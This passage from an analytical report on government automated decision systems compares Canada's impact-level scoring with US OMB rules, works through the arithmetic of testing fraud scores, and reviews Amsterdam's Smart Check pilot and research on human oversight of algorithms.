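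Some Canadian exclusions depend on an institution's legal status. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, including the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not a department under the relevant statute. The 2023 text also excluded seven offices that report to Parliament, including those of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* aimed to reduce the number of excluded organisations, and its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next amendments, removed the list of these offices.

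The Canadian directive does not cover research and testing as long as nobody uses the results in decisions about real clients. This appears to allow a silent trial, in which software scores live claims but no official sees the scores. The exclusion is sensible because such a trial harms no claimant and can supply good evidence for launch. OMB also excludes basic and applied research, except research meant to develop a particular application for an agency's own use.

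Canada's treatment of older systems is harder to justify. Its directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and to earlier ones only after a significant modification. OMB's memorandum covers both existing and new AI. Age does not make a system safer, and the designers of older systems did not have to assess their effects. Canada's cut-off can also discourage improvement. Suppose a set of rules from 2018 finds 400 fraudulent claims in every 5,000 investigations, and a replacement would find 700. The department would need an impact assessment and perhaps a peer review to adopt the replacement, but neither to keep the old rules.

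### How Canada scores a system

Canada assigns impact levels through the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that a department completes at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (how the department manages that risk).

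| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to a raw score. The tool deducts 15% from this score only if the department has at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more.

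The tool then converts the result into a percentage and assigns Level I (little or no impact) for 0–25%, Level II (moderate) for 26–50%, Level III (high) for 51–75% and Level IV (very high) for 76–100%. The published method does not specify the denominator, but 169, the highest possible raw score, is the only total that fits. A system with every risk point and no deduction then scores 100%. If the total were also reduced by 15%, the deduction would cancel out.

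For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 90 / 169, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of 169, which is Level II. The 15% reduction applies only at 62 or more mitigation points, so a system with 61 would stay at Level III, and points beyond 62 do not lower the score further.

If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the deduction affects these raw scores:

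| Raw score | Level without deduction | Level with deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 44–50 | II | I |
| 86–100 | III | II |
| 128–150 | IV | III |

A system with strong mitigation would therefore need at least 151 of the 169 risk points to stay at Level IV.

The deduction makes sense if the mitigation measures reduce harm, but many of them are processes, such as consulting interest groups, keeping an audit trail and completing a privacy assessment. These can help, though a department could earn points for them without showing that its system makes fewer mistakes. The threshold also gives a department with 30 mitigation points little incentive to do more, because it could double its efforts and still receive no deduction.

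The weighting is also likely to underrate schemes like Robodebt, in which simple software did serious damage. Questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 points, about 36%, while the other 109 concern the project, the software and the data. In principle, a simple formula could score all 60 points for its effects on people, nothing elsewhere, and end up at Level II, while a complicated system with little effect on anyone could score the other 109 and reach Level III. Real systems would rarely be so extreme, since a project also gains points for matters such as serving disadvantaged groups.

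### When nobody knows the answer

The Government of Canada instructs departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that is unsure whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it, but lenient for risk questions, because a risk that nobody has examined is scored as if it did not exist.

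Suppose a system has 80 points from the questions its department can answer, but the department cannot answer four other risk questions worth up to 3 points each. If those four score zero, the system gets 47%, which is Level II. If the worst answer to each is true, the system should have 92 points, or 54%, which is Level III.

The instruction is defensible at the design stage, because nobody may have chosen the data or the model yet, and giving every unanswered question its highest score would put many ordinary projects at Level III or IV. The second assessment, before launch, should correct the early answers. The government also tells departments to answer every question so that the score is accurate, and to be ready to supply documents as evidence.

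By the second assessment, though, a department that still cannot answer a question, such as whether its decisions are reversible, is not ready to run the system at low scrutiny. The instruction to give unknown risks the lowest score also discourages the department from investigating them, because what it finds can only raise the score or leave it the same. The company in Figueroa and colleagues' model has a similar reason not to investigate harm. The government could fix this by giving unknown risks the lowest score in the first assessment and the highest in the second.

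### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review. The table below follows its November 2024 draft of those amendments. The numbering differs in the adopted text. The current assessment tool lists the duty to consult lawyers under subsection 6.3.12, not 6.3.10 as in the draft. Details of the level requirements may also have changed.

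| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that directs clients to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a denial or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
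| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General, according to role | General, according to role | Recurring, with technical content | Same as Level III |
| Human decision | Software may decide alone; people can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

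An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, and a deputy head runs the whole department. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, testing the system, monitoring its results and telling people how to challenge a decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review starts at Level II.

The biggest increase in requirements is from Level II to Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. For the system with 90 risk points, the deduction therefore allows the software to refuse people without an official deciding each case. How much protection that removes depends on how well officials catch the software's errors. But the points system applies the deduction automatically, so nobody has to argue that an audit trail and some consultations are a good substitute for a human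 decision.

After the tool assigns a level, only a new assessment with updated information can change it. A department cannot lower its level just by carrying out the measures that the level requires. But it can plan those measures during design, count the relevant ones as mitigation in its second assessment and receive a lower final level. Some of the measures that helped lower the level may then no longer be required.

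The draft requires more than the 2023 text at the lowest impact levels. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version, Level I systems needed no notice or staff training, and Level I and II systems needed no specific approval. The draft also stops departments from substituting a journal article describing the system for peer review. This is an improvement, because a journal's referees might judge whether a method is new without considering whether it suits the people affected.

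The draft is less strict than the directive in one respect. It drops the requirement for recovery and continuity plans in case a system becomes unavailable, though other government security policies may still require them. Such plans matter here because a department that can work without its software for a week is also better able to stop using it permanently.

### Four levels or one category

The American system has a single threshold. An agency must apply the same minimum practices to every use above it, whether the AI helps decide on a small loan or on somebody's detention, and none of those practices applies to uses below it. OMB says that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, so an agency can test the detention tool more thoroughly. But the agency decides how much more, and outsiders have no published scale for checking that decision.

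A single category is easy to understand, and it prevents an agency from negotiating its way to a lower level. It works best when most of the uses it covers are about equally dangerous. When they are not, it has the same weakness as Shavell's uniform standards, with requirements that are too strict for the least dangerous uses and too lenient for the most dangerous.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, but in practice an agency that wants a lawful benefits system also faces one important threshold, which is whether the system is high-risk. The unacceptable level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Canada's scale has no equivalent, because even a system that scored 100% could go ahead with the Treasury Board's approval.

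With four impact levels instead of a single category, agencies gain less by misclassifying a system, but more of them are tempted to do it. If complying with a single category costs $200,000, an agency that can describe its system as falling outside the category saves the whole amount. If compliance at the four levels costs $20,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $300,000, moving a system down one level saves at most $150,000. But four levels have three boundaries between them, so more systems will be close to a boundary.

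The two designs also allow different kinds of cheating. An American agency has to argue about wording, for instance by claiming that a score is only one consideration among several. Under the memorandum, the agency's Chief AI Officer sets up the process for classifying uses, and OMB also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Agencies reclassified some systems in April 2026, when the compliance deadline arrived. A Canadian department can instead choose slightly milder answers to a few of the 65 questions. Each choice may look reasonable, and the final percentage looks more precise than the answers justify. But the department has to publish its results, so a critic can find and dispute individual answers. A summary of why an American agency considers its system not to be high-impact gives a critic less to dispute.

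Canada's levels are the better design overall because they impose some requirements on small systems and more on dangerous ones. Their main fault is that points for paperwork can offset serious effects on people. A short list of decisions with minimum levels could fix this. For example, any system that can stop somebody's income or housing support might start at Level III, whatever its mitigation score, and the questionnaire could raise it to Level IV but not lower it. The list would miss some harmful uses that nobody had thought of, as the European list can, but the questionnaire would still apply to those.

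## What an agency must show before launch

Once an agency knows that strict requirements apply to a system, it has to gather evidence that the system should launch. The evidence should show that the system is lawful for the agency to use, does what its supplier claims, improves on the existing process, and spreads its errors fairly across different groups of people.

### Lawful, working, better and fair

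An agency needs legal authority for both the decision and the data behind it. Robodebt's debts were unlawful regardless of how accurately the software calculated them. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, warns of the risk of running algorithms on data that an agency has no legal basis to process, or on poor data. For example, an applicant who once had too much in savings to qualify for a benefit may have since spent the money. If the municipality hasn't updated its records, the software may wrongly refuse the applicant. Accuracy tests can't establish legal authority, so the agency should confirm that it has this authority before paying for a model.

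To show that a system works, the agency must first ask what it predicts. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the social-science idea of validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A scoring model trained on past investigations may predict which claims officers would find suspicious rather than which claims are fraudulent.

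A common measure of predictive power is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a fraud score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim ranks above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Given two defendants, only one of whom has the outcome being predicted, those tools would rank the pair wrongly about 27% to 36% of the time.

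A tool with some predictive power may still predict no better than the people it assists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions when they have it. They find that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the tools. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) describes a new system as a policy change to evaluate against the baseline. The benefits agency should therefore compare the decisions of investigators who have the fraud score with those of investigators who don't.

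Fairness depends on which errors the agency counts and how it divides people into groups. A model can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another, as Amsterdam's officials found.

### Tests without a pass mark

OMB requires American agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to complete a seven-part impact assessment. The table lists the testing requirement first, then the parts of the assessment.

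| Requirement | What the agency must produce | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Which results are good enough |
| Purpose and benefit | Metrics or qualitative analysis, with a comparison to existing processes | How much better the system must be, if at all |
| Data and model | A summary of the data and its fitness for the purpose | How poor the data can be |
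| Potential impacts | An account of effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | How much harm is too much |
| Reassessment | A schedule and procedures | How often to reassess |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Whether savings must exceed costs |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Whether to act on the comments |
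| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | When that person should refuse |

The memorandum's other minimum practices, which cover monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback, don't set a pass mark either. An agency could find that a fraud score does worse than its officers, record the result accurately and launch the score anyway, provided an official signs. OMB tells agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation" is impossible, but it doesn't define "proper".

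OMB could require each agency to write down its own pass mark before it sees any results. An agency that chooses its standard afterwards can usually find a measure that makes the system look good. A single national pass mark would not work, because the same rules cover hazardous chemicals and benefit claims. For the fraud score, the agency might require that at least 20% of flagged claims prove fraudulent and that the score flag no more honest claimants than the officers do.

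The memorandum is weaker still on software that agencies buy. OMB only encourages agencies, where practicable, to test purchased AI in real-world conditions and to check that the vendor did not train the model on the test data. A model trained on the test cases can score very well on them and still fail on new ones.

### Why most flagged claimants may be honest

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits agency a new fraud score that detects 80% of fraudulent claims and has a false positive rate of 5%. It may sound as if anyone this score flags is probably guilty. But only 2% of the agency's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, so in a year the score would flag:

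- 2,000 × 0.80 = 1,600 fraudulent claims
- 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900 honest claims

About 75% of the people flagged (4,900 of 6,500) did nothing wrong. There are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the honest claimants produces more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for even half of the flagged people to be guilty.

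The vendor could also truthfully advertise this score as 94.7% accurate, because it classifies 94,700 claims correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that a model that always predicts that people won't reoffend can look very accurate if few people do.

Whether the agency should accept this score depends on how well officers choose cases without it. When officers choose 5,000 claims to investigate, they find 500 frauds and investigate 4,500 honest people. The score flags more claims than the 5,000 the agency can investigate, but if investigators took 5,000 of the flagged claims at random, they would find about 1,230 frauds and investigate about 3,770 honest people. The score is therefore much better at picking cases. It would do far more harm if the agency suspended payments to everyone it flagged, because 4,900 honest claimants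 would then lose income while they waited.

The mix of cases in a test can also hide the problem. Suppose the vendor tested its score on 1,000 closed investigations, half of which had found fraud. The score would flag 400 of the 500 fraudulent claims and 25 of the 500 honest ones, so 94% of its flags would be right. On the agency's live claims, only 25% would be right, even though the detection and false positive rates were the same. An agency should ask a vendor how many honest people the score would flag in the agency's own caseload.

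### How many test cases are enough

Some systems need a much lower error rate than a fraud score. Suppose an agency wants software to stop a pension automatically when it matches the pensioner to a death record, and will accept at most one wrong match in a thousand. It checks 300 matches and finds no mistakes. This is weak evidence that the software meets the limit, because software that was wrong once in a thousand matches would pass this test 74% of the time, and software with twice that error rate would pass 55% of the time.

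To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the agency needs enough error-free cases, n, that software with an error rate of p would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p.

Under the rule of three, an agency that tests a system on n cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the agency needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim.

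The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the software will meet and that somebody has established the right answer for each. Testing 3,000 easy matches does little to show how the software handles pensioners who share a name and a date of birth. An agency that wants the same assurance for a particular group also needs 3,000 cases from that group. If the group makes up 4% of pensioners, a simple random sample would need 75,000 people to include that many, so sampling the group separately would take less work.

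A fraud score will certainly make errors, and a small test may not show whether it beats the baseline. Suppose the score flags 50 of 1,000 honest claims in a test. The measured false positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%. At those rates, the score would wrongly flag between 3,500 and 6,300 honest people a year. The officers wrongly choose 4,500, so the agency still wouldn't know whether the score would wrongly select more people or fewer.

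### The case against prediction tools

Agencies have launched systems after far less testing than this. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people who debate the ethics of AI too often assume that it works. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 in which a technology's failure had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appeared after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims.

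Some of their examples come from government. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data, and the state disclosed the formula only after a court ordered it to. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those are shares of the roughly 33,900 tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 of the accusations were wrong.

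Raji and colleagues show that agencies sometimes skip basic checks before acting against people. They chose cases that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often government software fails.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument, which also covers tools that pass ordinary accuracy tests. The paper defines predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict an individual's future and make a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. The eight predict pretrial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool), job performance (HireVue), leaving school (EAB Navigate), creditworthiness (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (Optum ImpactPro) and life insurance risk (Velogica). The table gives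 an example of each of the seven flaws the paper identifies. Some of the examples come from outside the eight cases.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who seems likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra support would achieve little |
| The model predicts a poor substitute for what matters | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs instead of healthcare needs |
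| Live cases differ from training cases | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Technical fixes don't remove unfairness between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
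| People cannot effectively contest the results | Defendants cannot correct wrong criminal records that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their kidneys |

Wang and colleagues find full or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight cases. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate" and that the developers and agencies using them should have to justify their use. They argue that, until now, campaigners have had to prove harm one system at a time. They offer 27 questions for challenging a proposed tool and suggest alternatives such as simpler models, written categories, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

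The evidence is uneven. Wang and colleagues grade the evidence for every flaw in Velogica as only partial, the same grade they give to evidence from similar products and to their own analysis. Officials who decide without software share several of the flaws, since a caseworker also relies on poor substitutes for what matters and predicts people's lives badly. The argument gives agencies good reason to demand evidence about each tool, but it doesn't show that the tool will do worse than the existing process.

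### Defenders of prediction and the burden of proof

Johnson and Zhang defend automated decision systems by arguing that ordinary bureaucratic rules have vague goals and crude categories, and that nobody tests whether those rules work. Wang and colleagues reply that agencies could test their rules, and that a well-designed formula can be as accurate as machine learning on many tasks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. An agency should therefore test a simple checklist alongside any expensive model, since the checklist may do about as well and claimants can read it.

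Wang and colleagues say they found no real decisions that need only a prediction, because the best intervention always depended on its effects. A bail amount, for instance, can change whether a defendant reoffends. Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who only has to know whether it will rain because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A fraud score is somewhat closer to this example, because a claim is already honest or fraudulent when the agency scores it, but the agency still has to know what an investigation does to the person investigated.

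The best evidence for defenders comes from a randomised trial. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child-protection workers in an American county who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of families, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. In a sample of 4,681, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without changing the overall rate of investigation.

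The tool resembles the one in Allegheny County that Wang and colleagues criticise, and it predicts foster care, a similar proxy for maltreatment. But the workers combined the score with what they knew about the current allegation, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the score would have done alone. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved, though this was not statistically significant at the usual thresholds. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or about 190, so the trial provides less evidence about them.

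Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the child-protection agency did not produce, so their result is much more persuasive than a high AUC. But only live use can produce this kind of evidence, so a government that wants it should approve a randomised trial first and require good results before full launch.

The agency, rather than objectors, should bear the burden of proof, so that a system does not launch when the evidence is inconclusive. The agency holds the records and can run the tests, whereas a claimant cannot measure a false positive rate. It also has power over people who cannot go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when the consequences are severe and when a system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. By that standard, a model that finds people who are missing out on benefits needs less evidence than one that looks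 for fraud.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias as well as its software. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers were already making these choices, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of Eileen Guo and Gabriel Geiger's article for MIT Technology Review, describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model.

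The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff could understand and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

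Criticism from the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

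| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. When groups have different underlying rates of error or fraud, generally no adjustment can remove all these gaps. For example, suppose two groups of 10,000 people have fraud rates of 4% and 1%, and a score detects 80% of fraud with a 5% false positive rate in both. Then 480 of 800 flags (60%) are wrong in the group with more fraud, compared with 495 of 575 (86%) in the other. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would face needless investigations at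 the same rate.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

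To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not, and it did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, though Lighthouse Reports found that the model became less fair to full-time parents. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

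In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely more likely to find applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application the model scored in the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If it did, the city gave up the chance to compare the model with caseworkers on the same applicants.

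The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

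That was a reasonable use of the burden of proof, since the model had also failed to reduce investigations. The decision would have been much harder if the model had halved the number of people wrongly investigated, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it knew were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, told the reporters that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

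### Why the earlier tests misled the city

Lighthouse Reports finds it difficult to say exactly why the model did worse in the pilot. The mix of training cases was probably part of the reason. More than half of them had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56, which Lighthouse Reports thinks was too low a threshold for live use. The city could easily have raised it. But the mix can't explain everything, because the city had already tried the model on a year of ordinary applications and the results were encouraging.

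The city admitted that the definition of an application "worth investigating" was also open to interpretation. If the experts who checked the earlier applications were stricter or more lenient than the investigators in the pilot, the measured error rates would have changed even if the model had behaved the same way. An agency can check for this by giving the same files to several officers and seeing how often they agree.

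The city also appears to have judged the corrected model on the same applications that had revealed the bias. A correction can fit one set of applicants well and overshoot on the next, which would explain why the bias reversed. The city could have guarded against this by setting aside some applications to test the model on after it had finished changing it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that equal treatment by nationality might hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

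Chance may also have contributed to the gap, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 women wrongly flagged, compared with 120 men. If the model treated both sexes identically, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 8% of such pilots. The pilot therefore gave the city reason to worry about bias against women, but not firm proof.

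Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. A silent trial partly avoids this problem. Amsterdam could have run one on new applications for several months, with the scores hidden from caseworkers. Experts could then have checked everyone whom the model or the caseworkers flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, with no consequences for applicants. The city would have learned how the model and the caseworkers performed on the same applications, including how many bad ones each missed, before the model sent anyone to an investigator.

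## Human review as a condition of approval

A silent trial tests the software and the officials separately, but they usually work together once the system is in use. Many governments permit a risky system only if a person makes or checks the final decision. Canada requires a human decision at Levels III and IV, and New York's LOADinG Act, as signed, also required human review. This condition protects claimants only if officials notice when the software is wrong and change the result.

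### Why rules ask for a person

Officials who deal with the public have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, traces the demand for human review to this conflict. Software that stops benefits after a missed appointment is consistent, but it also cuts off a claimant who was in hospital. Keeping an official in charge seems to combine the software's consistency with human discretion, and it lets the government avoid choosing between banning a system and letting it decide alone.

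Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. Another fourteen, including Canada's directive, emphasise the official's discretion. The last seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, so that an agency cannot comply by having an official approve whatever the software suggests.

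None of those seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Green finds that they generally expect reviewers to be able to overrule the software, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes similar conditions and adds that reviewers need enough time, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decision to be fair.

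An agency can check the time requirement with arithmetic. Suppose software proposes 20,000 refusals a year and checking a file properly takes 30 minutes. The agency then needs 10,000 hours of review a year, which is the work of nearly seven officers at 1,500 hours each. If it employs only two, they have nine minutes per file.

Authority is harder to check, because officials may have it formally but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS report describes heavy workloads, poor training and local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Robodebt, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

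### Green's argument

Green argues that even well-supported reviewers are unlikely to do what the policies expect. Studies in many fields have found automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

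Explanations don't reliably help either, and they can make people trust bad advice more. The EDPS report cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell when they received wrong recommendations with explanations that were easy to follow.

Second, Green claims that human review makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

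Human review also shifts blame for a system's errors onto the people who check its output. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the people who chose to use it had more control over that problem than the investigators did.

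Green would therefore make an agency justify both the system and its human oversight before launch. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could mostly decide alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, while people should decide alone if the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only with good evidence that it improves their decisions. That evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system.

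The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for this is the process in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on a proposed surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval before using it.

A vote can settle questions that can't be resolved by experiment, such as whether a system is proportionate, but it is a poor way to find out whether officers catch errors. Amsterdam's Participation Council called Smart Check disproportionate, and the city continued with it. Under Green's scheme, an elected body would have had to decide whether that objection was right. The process would be too slow for small tools, and Green would apply it only to uses whose stakes exceed some threshold.

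His first claim is harder to assess because it combines two comparisons. Much of his evidence is that people do worse when they depart from an algorithm than they would by following it, which is a reason to doubt the value of review. But he also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, which is a reason to launch the system. An agency has to compare officials alone, software alone, and the two together. Review is worth having if the two together do better than the software alone, and the system is worth launching if they do better than the officials alone.

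### Call screeners with wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the data used to calculate the score, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

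De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. The tool clearly influenced staff, who investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the others after the launch. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because after the investigations social workers offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second.

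Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but the drop is small. In a fraud system, where the usual harm is an unnecessary investigation, scores that are too high would be the more important error.

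Conditions for catching errors were also unusually favourable. Staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The fault was also fairly easy to catch, since someone reading the file could see a family history that the score had missed. Staff would find it harder to correct a model that had the right facts but weighed them badly. The study used past records, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

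The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills gives firmer evidence that workers and a similar score can do better together than either would alone.

### A judge with and without a score

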